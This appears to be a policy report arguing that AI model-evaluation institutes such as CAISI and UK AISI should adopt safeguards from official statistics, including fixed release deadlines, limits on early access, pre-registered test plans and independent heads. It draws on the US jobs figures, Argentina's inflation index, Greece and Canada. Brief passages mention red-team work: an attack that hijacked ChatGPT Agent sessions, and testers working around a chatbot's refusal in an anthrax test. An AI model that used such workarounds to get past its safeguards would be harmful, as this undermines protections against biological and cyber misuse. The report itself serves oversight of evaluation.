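Curlee proposes that Congress give the intelligence ombudsman the protections of an inspector general and a direct reporting line to the congressional oversight committees, and prohibit removing the ombudsman without advance written notice. She would also require the ombudsman to review the dismissal of any senior officer of the National Intelligence Council, such as the dismissals that followed the Tren de Aragua assessment, and send the result to the committees.

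The direct line to the congressional committees is the most useful part. Zulauf's report reached the Senate because the committee had asked for it and Ratcliffe let it through. The CIA ombudsman's latest annual staff survey recorded a significant rise in concern about political influence on analysis since Trump returned to office, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). The agency has not released the results. The public knows of them only through anonymous sources, and nobody outside the agency can judge how serious the rise is without knowing how many people responded. An ombudsman with a direct line could have given the committees the figures.

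Legal protection from removal does not always keep officials in their jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Curlee concedes that perhaps no reform can restrain an administration willing to bend the law, and aims only to make interference harder.

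However, analysts may speak less freely to someone who reports to politicians, and the politicians may use what they hear for political advantage. All three members of the Central Command task force were Republicans investigating a Democratic administration. Democrats are now preparing their own investigations of the intelligence agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Sending every report to the senior members of both parties at the same time, as Zulauf did, would make selective leaks less rewarding. Keeping a confidential adviser separate from the investigator would also be sensible, because an analyst could then ask for advice without triggering a report to Congress.

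Protections would not give an ombudsman investigators, either. Zulauf carried out his inquiry with one deputy, while Fine had more than 30 people and still needed well over a year. An AI institute's ombudsman could manage with a smaller staff than Fine's, but only if the law also guaranteed access to test logs. The ombudsman could use the logs to settle many questions that intelligence investigators have to reconstruct from interviews.

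## What rules protect official statistics?

Statistical agencies in most democracies follow the principle that ministers may ask for a new statistic, but the agency decides how to measure it, what the report contains and when it comes out. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, write for a customer, and the officials who run them decide what the public may read. In June 2026, CAISI received an instruction to stop publishing its assessments. An American statistical agency could have cited a federal regulation against such an order, but the regulation does not cover CAISI.

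### Professional control of methods

The broadest rules are the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), ten paragraphs that the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. They call on statistical agencies to choose their methods and presentation "according to strictly professional considerations", to publish their sources and methods, and to release results impartially. They also say agencies may use data about a person or company only for statistics.

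The principles also entitle an agency to comment when someone misuses its figures. CAISSI has no statute and therefore no such legal right. With that right, it could have confirmed or qualified Anthropic's account of its safeguard tests in summer 2026 without asking the Commerce Department.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so the protection depends mostly on national rules.

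### Fixed release dates and limited early access

In 1971 the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it described unemployment figures as they came out. Congress responded with monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, according to *Statistical Policy Directive 4* from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. OMB also issued Directive 3, and most of the current rules date from that directive's 1985 revision, *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation*. It applies to the statistics that the government designates as principal economic indicators, which now number 36, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*.

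Before each year begins, an agency must publish the date and time of every release in that year. It should publish monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they cover. It may change a release date only in special, unforeseen circumstances and must explain the change in full, so an official could not delay a bad figure until after an election without doing so publicly.

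The president receives the figures as soon as they are ready, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The agency may show them to others at most 30 minutes before release, under conditions that prevent leaks or trading.

Other executive branch officials must then wait before commenting, so that the public sees the number before the government's interpretation of it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) cut the wait from the original hour to 30 minutes because communication had become faster. But in 2019, the Council of Professional Associations on Federal Statistics (COPAFS) had argued in its *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* that the wait mattered more now that officials could bypass the press and speak directly to the public.

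Directive 3 also requires agencies to announce a planned change of method in a monthly or quarterly series at least three reports ahead, and to describe its effect in the first report that uses the new method. Agencies must label preliminary figures, explain unusual revisions, and correct their method if revisions keep going in the same direction. Every three years, they evaluate each indicator's accuracy and whether they released it on time.

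### The American trust regulation

In 2014, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Directive 1, which gave statistical agencies four responsibilities: to be relevant and timely, credible and accurate, objective, and careful with confidential data. Congress wrote these into the Evidence Act, which became law in January 2019. OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), which statisticians call the trust regulation, gives the details.

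The rule covers 16 agencies. Each decides which statistics to publish, what they contain, when to release them and which methods to use. The department above it must let it publish "without requiring clearance of the content" by outside officials, and must stop department staff from commenting before the release. The agency also controls its own website and must be able to update it without relying on a department official. This control would have been useful to CAISI in May 2026, when officials took down its announcement of its testing agreements.

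The regulation still appears to be in force. *The Public Trust Rule Turns One* quotes Nancy Potok, a former US chief statistician, as saying a year after OMB finalised the rule that nobody had moved to withdraw or change it. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* still described it as binding in August 2026. Departments have until 10 December 2026 to revise any policies that impede it. This year, however, the Commerce Department has restricted its statistical bureaus' privacy methods and cut a ban on political interference from its scientific-integrity policy.

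The Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and NIST are all part of the Commerce Department, but NIST is not one of the 16 recognized statistical agencies and units. The commerce secretary can therefore require clearance of a model evaluation, but not of a report on economic growth.

OMB could not easily add CAISSI to the list, because the law reserves recognition for bodies that work mainly for statistical purposes. That means describing groups "without identifying the individuals or organizations that comprise such groups," but a model evaluation identifies the model and its maker. CAISSI would need its own rule, though the Department of Commerce would not have to invent the procedure. Its *Economic and Demographic Statistical Product Releases* (2012) already sets one out for its statistical agencies.

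An institute that copied the American rules would inherit two weaknesses. First, the White House supervises the rules through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), although they exist partly to restrain the White House. Second, the rules give most of the power to the head of the agency, and an acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to use that power against the people who will make the appointment. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 Midyear Update* that only 6 of the 13 main statistical agencies had a permanent head on 1 July.

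### Britain's separate regulator

The UK Parliament's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* created a board, now called the UK Statistics Authority, that checks statisticians from outside the department producing the figures. Most of the board's members come from outside its staff, and whoever appoints them may dismiss them only on listed grounds, such as long absence, bankruptcy or misconduct. Publishing an awkward figure is not on the list, though someone could argue that the last ground, being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job, covers it.

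The board employs both the National Statistician, who runs the production of statistics, and a Head of Assessment, who judges them. The board's outside members appoint the Head of Assessment, so the National Statistician has no say in the choice. The Head of Assessment's office, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), applies the rules in its *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (2025). In June, Humpherson (2026) reminded departments in *The refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics* that OSR had intended to regulate by this edition from its release in October 2025.

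OSR cannot fine anyone, and the Act rules out lawsuits over breaches of the code. OSR's main sanction is removing a quality label, which the Act calls "National Statistics". It must do this, and publish its assessment, if a statistic stops meeting the code. It can also complain publicly about what a department fails to measure. A regulator with that power could have asked CAISI why its censorship results had disappeared.

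The procedure for ministers who have not requested an assessment would also be worth copying. If the regulator thinks an assessment is appropriate, it notifies the minister and puts the notice before Parliament. The minister can still refuse, but must give Parliament the reasons.

UK AISI's published success rates arguably count as official statistics already, because the Act's definition includes statistics produced by a government department, and UK AISI is part of one. Neither the institute nor the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) appears to treat them that way, and OSR would need help to judge the quality of a cyber test. But UK AISI could follow the code voluntarily, as OSR's *Refreshing the Code of Practice for Statistics* encourages all data producers to do.

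Early access is the weak part of the British system, because the Act forbids the code from dealing with it. The UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-release access* explains that ministers set the rules for early access, and the regulator only checks that departments follow them. The limit for UK government statistics is normally 24 hours, compared with half an hour in the United States. Civil Service World's *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to statistics* reports that a House of Commons committee asked the government to let the Authority set the policy and to show figures to as few people as possible, only a few hours ahead. Ministers kept the power, but the Office for National Statistics largely ended early access to its own figures in 2017, which showed that a government could manage without it.

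DSIT does at least publish the job titles of everyone who saw its official statistics early. Under the Department for Business and Trade's *Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008*, if someone breaks the conditions of early access, the department's chief statistician notifies the regulator and can temporarily withdraw that person's access.

### Europe's rules on the chief statistician

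The 2017 European Statistics Code of Practice says governments should choose the heads of statistical offices on professional criteria only. The law should list the grounds for removing them, and none of those grounds may compromise professional or scientific independence. Under the code, the head alone decides on methods and on the content and timing of releases, and the office must keep those releases separate from political statements.

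If that code had applied to CAISI, the government could not properly have removed Collin Burns because of its quarrel with Anthropic, though it could still have declined to appoint him because of a conflict of interest.

The European case also shows that a protected office can exist inside a political body. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is like the AI Office in being part of the European Commission. Yet EU law gives Eurostat's director-general sole responsibility for statistical methods and releases. The EU could give the same protection to whoever runs the AI Office's model evaluations, while the rest of the office continued to enforce the AI Act.

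### What an institute could adopt now

**Release authority** is the protection that AI evaluation institutes could adopt most easily. An institute's technical head could decide what to publish and when, after consulting ministers, security agencies and the developer. The trust regulation requires statistical agencies to consult their departments about what users need, so agencies can listen to policymakers and remain independent. Security officials would still need the power to remove classified details.

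This would not stop a developer from using access to its next model as leverage.

**Political comment** should be in a separate document. A statistical agency would have released the 2025 DeepSeek results on their own, before Lutnick commented. A 30-minute wait between release and comment is enough for an unemployment rate, which people can read in seconds, but few people could read a 20-page evaluation in that time. One working day would be more sensible for evaluations.

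A statistical agency publishes its methods, including its questionnaire, and keeps the answers secret. An AI evaluation institute often has to keep its questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model on them. The institute can still publish how it chose the questions and scored the answers, the model's settings, and a few retired questions.

It can also adopt Directive 3's rule that agencies describe the effects of changes in method. Under that rule, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 would have described the effect of dropping abstract reasoning, for example by recalculating V4 Pro's lag without it.

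Corrections should be dated and public. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) already requires staff to correct honest errors and notify the people affected. The order covers every part of the department, so it presumably applies to CAISSI. A public change log would go further by also showing readers edits that nobody had classed as errors.

Preliminary scores will tend to be lower than later ones, because testers usually get more out of a model as they spend longer on it. Directive 3 tells agencies to correct this kind of one-way revision. If an institute's scores had risen by an average of six percentage points between its first and final reports, it could print that figure beside each new preliminary score.

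**A list of early readers** would take little work to produce, and UK AISI's department already publishes one for its statistics. But the British Act defines pre-release access as seeing statistics "in their final form", and an official or company that wants to change a finding needs to see it earlier. The institute's list should therefore include everyone outside the testing team who saw a draft, and when they saw it. It should also name any companies that did, since an unpublished finding about a publicly traded company could move its share price.

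### A deadline instead of a calendar

A statistical agency can set its publication dates a year ahead because it publishes an unemployment rate every month, but an AI evaluation institute does not know when developers will release their next models. The institute could instead promise to publish each finding within 45 days of the model's public release, and to announce the exact date as soon as its head has chosen it.

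CAISI's record suggests that 45 days is feasible. It published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within 31 days of the model's release, and it finished its joint study of Kimi K3 with UK AISI within a week of release. Both models were open-weight or soon to be, but an institute that tests a closed model before release has already done some of the work by the release date.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March. The institute's report is due by 15 April, and the head announces that it will appear on 26 March. Two days before that date, a ministry asks for a delay until after a trade summit in May. The head may refuse. If the head agrees, the institute must publish the new date and the reason, in this case that the ministry asked it to wait until after the summit. Many ministers would rather have the finding published on time than have that reason made public.

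Some delays would be justified. If testers had found a vulnerability that the developer had not yet fixed, the institute could publish the scores on time and withhold the details of the attack. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a vulnerability, and an institute could use the same limit. For other cases, it could follow the model of Directive 3, which requires an agency head to apply for an exception before breaking a rule and to show why the exception is necessary.

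At the Home Office, the chief statistician decides whether an unscheduled release is necessary, for example when figures have become public early. The department then explains why it is publishing and gives notice, even if only a few hours. An evaluation institute could follow the same procedure whenever a company or minister quoted an unpublished finding, and release the full finding so that everyone had the same information.

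Developers could exploit a deadline tied to a model's release in ways they could not exploit a fixed publication calendar. A developer could grant access only on the day of release, leaving the testers to rush. The 45 days should run from the release or from the start of full access, whichever is later, and the report should print both dates. A developer might also offer a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Starting the count when the first outside customer receives the model would cover that case. For models that never leave the company, the institute could publish an annual count of evaluations completed but not released.

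The largest loophole is not testing a model at all. An institute could close it by announcing in advance which kinds of model it will always test, but the workload might be too great. If six developers each released four major models a year, the institute would have to do 24 evaluations, three times NIST's most ambitious target for fiscal 2027. A short standard report on every model, with full reports on a few, would be more realistic.

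### Confidentiality and long-running series

Governments can often compel people and companies to answer a census or survey, and in return the statistical agency promises to keep each answer secret and never to use it against them. Under American law, an employee who deliberately reveals confidential data can be sentenced to up to five years in prison.

An evaluation institute cannot make this bargain. Outside the EU, it cannot compel a developer to take part. Nor can it promise that its findings won't be used against the developer, because the findings are useful when officials can act on them. The Commerce Department has put export controls on Anthropic's models, and may or may not have relied on CAISI's tests to do so. The European AI Office can use an evaluation to enforce the law against the company it tested.

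The usual way to protect respondents also fails when there are so few of them. Statistical agencies publish totals and averages, which hide any one answer among thousands. Suppose an institute tested one model from each of three companies and published only their average success rate, 50%. A company that knew its own model had scored 70% could calculate that its two rivals averaged 40%. If two of the companies shared their scores, they could calculate the third's exactly. The average also wouldn't help a hospital choose between the three models.

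The institute should instead make a narrower promise. It could keep a developer's trade secrets, such as the design of its safeguards, confidential and use them only for the evaluation. It would still name the model when it published the result.

**Stable series** are the other practice that fits AI evaluation poorly. Economists want to compare this year's unemployment rate with one from decades ago, so agencies change their methods rarely and slowly. A model test can stop being useful in a year or two. The mathematics tests in CAISI's May 2026 evaluation could no longer distinguish the best models from one another. If an institute with a quarterly series announced a change three reports ahead, it would give about nine months' notice, and the old test might be useless by then.

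To keep a price index comparable over time when they replace its basket of goods, statisticians measure both baskets for a while and link the two series where they overlap. An institute could likewise run at least one model on both its old test and its new one.

Say Model A solves 90% of the old test and 40% of the new one. Its odds of solving a task are 9 to 1 on the old test (0.9 ÷ 0.1) and 2 to 3 on the new one (0.4 ÷ 0.6), so the new test divides its odds by 13.5. A later model, B, solves 70% of the new test, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 13.5 gives 31.5 to 1, so B would probably have solved about 97% of the old test.

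The calculation assumes that both tests measure the same skill and that the tasks within each are about equally hard. Neither assumption will be quite true, and an error in one link carries over into the next. Using several models for each link would reduce the error. But after four or five changes of test, an institute should not claim to know precisely how much models have improved since the first test.

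### Registering an evaluation before testing

A release calendar works because the agency commits to a publication date before anyone knows the figure. For an unemployment rate, the date is nearly all the agency has to commit to, since the question and method stay the same from month to month. An evaluation institute chooses its question, comparators and scoring separately for each model, so even if it published on time, someone could change any of them after seeing the results. To get the same protection, the institute would also have to commit to these choices in advance.

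The institutes' international network already recommends that evaluators approve their experiments beforehand. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but outsiders had to take its word for it. A register would provide proof. An entry for a cyber evaluation might look like this:

| Item | What the institute registers |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model break into a small company's network without human help? |
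| Comparators | The highest-scoring American model and the highest-scoring open-weight model in our last report |
| Effort | Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, with the same computing budget for every model |
| Scoring | Share of tasks solved at least once, after two people have read every transcript |
| Wording | "Behind" only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Publication | Within 45 days of public release |

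The comparators are set by a rule rather than a list of names, so nobody can swap in a weaker rival later. Fixing these choices matters because each one left open gives an official more results to choose from. With three comparators, two scoring methods and two budgets, an official could report any of 12 results. If all the models were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a gap by luck, the chance of at least one such gap would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The true figure would be lower because the comparisons share data, but still well above 5%.

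A public plan could show a developer which tests to prepare for, or reveal that an unreleased model exists. The institute could avoid this by first publishing only a hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the text. Changing one word would change the code, so when the institute later published the plan with its report, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the text was the original. A body outside the ministry, such as another country's institute, could hold a sealed copy.

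Each entry should have a number and eventually record whether the evaluation was published, delayed or abandoned, and why. Otherwise an institute could register five plans and publish only the one with a welcome result. Numbered entries would also have let outsiders count the evaluations that had started but never appeared during the silence of June 2026. Registration shows when someone chose a slanted question, but it cannot stop a minister from choosing one.

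Testers may sometimes have to depart from the plan, for example because a task is broken or a server is faulty. They should be free to do so if they record the change and, where possible, report the score both with and without it.

**Exploratory work** is harder to register in advance. In UK AISI's anthrax test, the experts switched to a custom algorithm only after the chatbot refused them. CAISI could not have registered the attack it used to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent, because its testers had to find the weaknesses first. If an institute allowed only registered tests, it would miss the surprises that make expert testing worthwhile. Staff might also defeat the purpose of registration by writing vague plans to keep their options open.

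For this part of the work, an institute could register the effort instead of the method, for example four people working for five days with safeguards on, and label the results as exploratory. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whether or not anyone planned the attack. A claim about how often the attack works needs a separate registered test on new tasks, because testers tend to remember the versions that succeeded. If the testers find nothing, the report should say so and state how many people looked and for how many days.

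## Have the statistical rules held under pressure?

The rules have protected figures better than they have protected statisticians. Agencies in the United States, Greece and Canada kept publishing honest figures, but the American chief statistician lost her job, the Greek one went on trial and the Canadian one resigned. In Argentina, the government published false inflation figures for almost nine years, and outsiders exposed them by measuring prices themselves.

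### The American jobs figures, 2025–2026

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported slow job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED". He offered no evidence except earlier errors in the bureau's figures, which the bureau had corrected in public.

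*The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (American Statistical Association, 2025) notes that McEntarfer was in the middle of a four-year term set by law. But the term gave her little protection, because under the statute the commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed". The trust regulation covered the bureau's methods and releases but didn't protect its commissioner's job.

The figures seem to have withstood the pressure. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no evidence of manipulation and says the bureau went on to report that jobs were lost in several months. On 7 August 2026 the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Hours later, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist from the bureau, as her successor by 51 votes to 47. Trump had first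 nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The head of CAISSI does not need Senate confirmation, so senators have no such chance to object.

A commissioner would also need a lot of help to falsify the figures. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the bureau's only political appointee, and that career staff would approve any changes in method and announce them in advance. A model evaluation may involve only a few people, which makes it easier to influence.

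But the bureau is weaker than it was. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) estimates that the bureau lost 22% of its staff after fiscal 2024. The administration disbanded its advisory committees, and the bureau suspended collection of roughly 15% of the consumer price sample in 72 areas. Nobody has shown that these cuts were meant to bias the bureau's figures. But smaller samples make the figures less precise, and the larger revisions that may follow could invite more accusations of rigging.

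Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to estimate how much the dismissal increased uncertainty about economic policy. They used an index based on how many newspaper articles mention such uncertainty, which averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week after. They subtracted about 8 points of the rise to account for the large job revisions. Of the remaining 118 points, they attributed 18.6%, or 22 points, to the dismissal, because that share of the articles mentioning uncertainty also named McEntarfer or the bureau.

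Earlier research had linked a 90-point rise over a month to a 1.1% fall in industrial production. If the whole economy responds the same way, the loss for one week is 1.1% × 22/90 × 12/52, or about 0.06% of GDP. That comes to $19 billion, compared with the bureau's annual budget of $704 million.

The estimate is rough. The loss came to $73 billion when the researchers instead divided the rise between McEntarfer and a Federal Reserve governor who resigned the same day. One of the researchers, Erica Groshen, is a former commissioner with an obvious attachment to the bureau. Even if the figure is right, businesses and workers bore the loss, so it may not deter a president.

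### Argentina's consumer price index, 2007–2015

Argentina's annual inflation rate passed 12% in 2006. In January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and removed the people who calculated the consumer price index.

INDEC had a published method for the index and a duty to keep its sources' data secret. La Voz reported that Guillermo Moreno, the domestic trade secretary, had pressed staff to hand over confidential data and change the method. The prosecution's outline of its case, *Indice del alegato fiscal Causa 5197 Manipulacion de datos del Indec* (Ministerio Público Fiscal, 2024), also lists the harassment and resignations of two senior price statisticians, Graciela Bevacqua and Clyde Trabucchi. The rules let staff refuse Moreno's requests but did not stop the government from replacing the staff.

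Private economists and provincial governments soon reported much higher inflation. The government replied that their samples were too small. In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) answered that objection by using software to record every price on a large supermarket's website each day. He combined the prices using INDEC's weights for each category of goods, and tested much the same method in four other countries.

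| Country | Average annual inflation, online prices | Official figure for the same goods |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Inflation measured from online prices also closely matched the official rate in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina the gap remained when Cavallo used a different supermarket, or only goods under price controls. He also rebuilt INDEC's basic food basket of 45 goods, whose composition was public. Its price had risen 91% by March 2011, compared with 31% in the official version. When striking farmers blocked roads in March 2008, online food prices rose sharply while the official food index barely changed.

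Cavallo could reproduce the official index almost exactly by taking a third of the inflation he observed. He inferred that someone was probably changing the totals at the end of the process, which only a few people saw, rather than thousands of separate prices. The false figures also distorted other statistics. The official poverty rate in early 2011 was 9.9%, but it was 25.9% when calculated with his prices.

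In February 2011 the government imposed large fines on economists for publishing their own estimates and threatened them with prison. One consultancy, Economía & Regiones, stopped publishing the next month because of "unjust persecution", according to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*. El Cronista reports that appeal courts later annulled fines on several firms. Cavallo worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collected his prices from abroad, so the government could not easily stop him.

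The manipulation continued after it was exposed. The International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina in 2013, but *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) dates the end of the manipulation to December 2015, when a new government took office. A court sentenced Moreno only in August 2024, giving him three years in prison and banning him from public office for six (MercoPress, *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence*, 2024). Cholila Online (2025) reports that the prison sentence is suspended and that an appeal court upheld the conviction in May 2025, leaving the Supreme Court as his only remaining appeal.

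### Greece and Andreas Georgiou

Greece had misreported its public finances for years when Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the International Monetary Fund, took over its new statistical authority in August 2010. In spring 2009 the government had put that year's deficit at 3.7% of GDP. By April 2010 the estimate had risen to 13.6%, and in November Georgiou's office raised it to 15.4%. Eurostat, which checks EU countries' deficit figures and can publish its doubts about them, accepted the new figure without reservation.

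Greek critics accused Georgiou of exaggerating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that foreign lenders wanted. In 2013 prosecutors charged him with a felony that carried a possible life sentence. Judges dismissed the case more than once, but the supreme court revived it, and it did not end until 2019.

In 2017 an appeal court convicted Georgiou on a lesser charge and gave him a suspended two-year sentence for sending the deficit figures to Eurostat without a vote by his authority's board. The European Statistics Code of Practice leaves that decision to the head of the office alone, so the court convicted him for following the code. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because its supreme court had not explained why it refused to refer the question to the EU's highest court.

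Eurostat accepted Greek figures throughout Georgiou's five years in the post. Its support protected the figures and gave him a strong defence, but Eurostat had no power over Greek prosecutors.

### Canada's voluntary census

In 2010 the Canadian government decided to replace the compulsory long census form, which asked about subjects such as income and housing, with a voluntary survey. This was legal because Canada's statistics law left the final say to the minister, and only custom kept ministers out of technical questions.

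The minister, Tony Clement, publicly suggested that Statistics Canada was comfortable with the change. On 21 July the chief statistician, Munir Sheikh, resigned and published a statement saying that a voluntary survey "can not" replace a compulsory census.

About 69% of the households that received the voluntary survey in 2011 answered it, compared with about 94% for the compulsory form in 2006. The government had tried to compensate by sending it to one household in three instead of one in five. But a larger sample does not correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't. Suppose 20% of households are poor, and half of them answer, compared with 75% of the others. The estimated poverty rate will be about 14%, no matter how many households receive the survey.

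Nobody falsified anything, and Statistics Canada published the response rates and withheld results for about a quarter of municipalities because the data were too poor. Outsiders could see the problem but could not collect better data, because no private body can compel households to answer.

A new government restored the compulsory long-form census in November 2015. Two years later Parliament changed the law so that the chief statistician has a fixed term, can lose the job only for good cause, and decides on methods. The cabinet can still overrule those decisions, but only through an order that goes before Parliament. The law does not require the long form to be compulsory, so a future government could abolish it again, though it would have to do so more publicly.

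### Trading on British figures before their release

Better evidence supports the rules on early access, because researchers can compare financial markets before and after a change. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended most early access to its figures in July 2017. Until then, the official code called for strict limits on how many people saw a figure a day early, but the number who saw GDP figures early grew from 10 or 11 in 2006–2009 to about 50 by 2015.

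In *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) studied the prices of pound–dollar futures from 2012 to 2019. These futures are contracts to exchange the two currencies at a later date. For each release, they calculated the surprise, the difference between the published figure and the median forecast of professional economists. If nobody knows a figure early, the pound should not move in the direction of the surprise until the release.

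Before July 2017, the market moved ahead of the release for three of the four ONS series that affected it: consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production. On average, 42% of the total price movement came before the release, mostly in the last half hour. A typical surprise in retail sales moved the pound by about 0.22%, including 0.10 percentage points before the release. Two private business surveys, which officials did not see in advance, showed no such early movement.

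After the change, the early movement in the ONS series fell by about 94%, and the reaction at the moment of release grew by 32%. The reaction to the private surveys shrank over the same period, so a general change in the market is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers also tested whether the Brexit vote explained them and found no sign that it did.

The study did not identify anyone who leaked or traded on a figure. The researchers had to pool the releases because each series had only 30 monthly releases after the change. GDP showed no significant early movement even though dozens of people saw it in advance, which is puzzling. Some traders may have forecast better than the economists, but that would not explain why their advantage disappeared when early access ended.

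Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues had already used the same method in *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2019), finding early trading before 9 of 20 market-moving American releases. According to Techne, a group of British universities, Wall Street Journal reporters applied the method to Britain and Germany, and both countries' statistical offices then tightened their rules. Outsiders could do this because they had access to the release times, forecasts and market prices.

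The British result suggests that publishing a list of early readers would not be enough for an AI evaluation institute. British departments already published such lists, and the suspicious trading stopped only when most of the people on them lost access.

### Did the rules prevent interference, expose it or make it costly?

| Case | Did the figures stay honest? | How did outsiders learn of the pressure? | Who paid? |
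|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, on current evidence | The president announced it | McEntarfer, and perhaps the economy |
| Argentina | No | Staff protests and private price indices | The public; Moreno after 17 years |
| Greece | Yes, after 2010 | Open court cases | Georgiou |
| Canada | Yes, but less complete | Sheikh's resignation | Sheikh and users of the census |

None of the rules prevented a determined government from acting against a chief statistician or the agency's work, but they were better at making interference visible. Because the American bureau publishes on fixed dates, Trump could not quietly hold back a bad report, and he attacked its author in public. CAISI had no release dates, so the public learned of the June 2026 instruction to stop publishing from a newspaper.

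The people responsible for interference rarely faced serious consequences, and any punishment came late. Argentina's courts convicted Moreno long after the false figures had served their purpose.

Outside checks mattered most where the agency had failed. Argentina's falsification might have remained a rumour without private price indices, and Greece's corrected deficit would have been easier to dismiss without Eurostat. In America, a false jobs figure would soon conflict with state tax records and the monthly estimate from ADP, a payroll company. Canada, by contrast, had no outside source that could replace a census.

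These checks catch large falsehoods better than small ones. Cavallo's online index for Brazil drifted from honest official figures for months at a time because it relied on one supermarket chain. If Argentina had taken one percentage point off its inflation rate instead of about twelve, his data could not have proved it.

Private indices also take time to build. One Argentine consultant told GlobalCapital that before 2007 nobody paid for them, because everyone trusted the official figures. The research foundation FIEL started its index in 2008, a year after the takeover.

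### Who could repeat an AI evaluation?

An outsider who doubts an institute's finding can test the same model, if they can get it.

| Model | Who can repeat the test | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Anyone with enough computing power | Private questions, hazardous content, cost |
| Closed, on sale | Any customer the developer accepts | The same, plus safeguards and unannounced updates |
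| Closed, unreleased | The developer and anyone it admits | No access |

Open-weight models are the easiest to check because a downloaded model is a fixed file. Two laboratories can confirm that their copies are identical, use the same settings and repeat the test years later. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't see their questions. A government that disliked the results could pressure laboratories in its own country, but a foreign laboratory could carry on, as Cavallo did. The largest models need expensive servers, but a university can rent the servers, as CAISI did for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

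Once a closed model is on sale, outsiders can test it by sending questions to the company's servers. But the company may have changed the model since the institute's test, and its safeguards may block the hacking or biology tasks that matter most. It can also close the account of an evaluator who breaks its terms of use. Outsiders can't test a model before its release, though another government's institute might get access. But the White House showed in September 2026 that it could ask companies to withhold models from Britain's institute.

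**Private test questions** make CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro hard for outsiders to check, even though the model is open-weight. Anyone can run the public mathematics tests, but those contributed little to the estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind. PortBench, a software test that contributed much more, is private, so outsiders cannot rerun it. Epoch AI's index is a useful alternative because it relies on other tests, much as Cavallo relied on other prices. Its estimate is somewhat shorter, which makes a lag of several months more believable but doesn't settle whether eight is right.

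**Hazardous content** further restricts checking. If an institute published its questions on making a pathogen more dangerous, with the correct answers, it could help the people it was worried about. Outside biologists could write their own questions, but few have the expertise and secure facilities, and they would have the same reasons not to publish.

An outsider could reproduce GLM-5.2's score but not the scores of the American models it was compared with, because CAISI tested versions of those models that the public cannot get. The claim that GLM-5.2 was six months behind depends on both sets of scores, so an outsider could not fully check it.

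Chance also limits what a repeat test can prove. Suppose an institute reports that a model solved 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%, and a university finds that the same model solved 18 of its own 40 tasks, or 45%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 21 percentage points, so the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks each and the same percentages, the margin would be under 7 points, and the university could conclude that the two tests really differed. It would still have to work out whether the institute had slanted its test or the university had written easier tasks.

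INDEC had published its method before the takeover, so Cavallo could use the same method at first on his website, Inflación Verdadera. The government therefore could not easily blame the gap between his inflation figures and the official ones on a different way of calculating. An AI evaluation institute that publishes its methods while relations are good would give outsiders the same advantage if it later came under pressure.

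Outsiders can currently check CAISI's published findings on Chinese open-weight models much more easily than its unpublished tests of unreleased American models, in which both the developers and the White House have more at stake.

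## Can secret evaluations be kept honest?

Officials can keep an evaluation both secret and honest, but only if someone outside their chain of command can read the full report and tell the public whether the official summary is fair. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified system for testing American models, and his order does not provide for such a reader.

### The case for secrecy

Suppose an institute reports that a model can take over one make of industrial controller, but only with a certain debugging tool. An attacker who reads this learns which model to use, what to attack and which tool to add. The manufacturer can at least patch the controller. A report on exactly where a model helped a novice make a pathogen could do more lasting harm, because there may be no quick defence against the pathogen.

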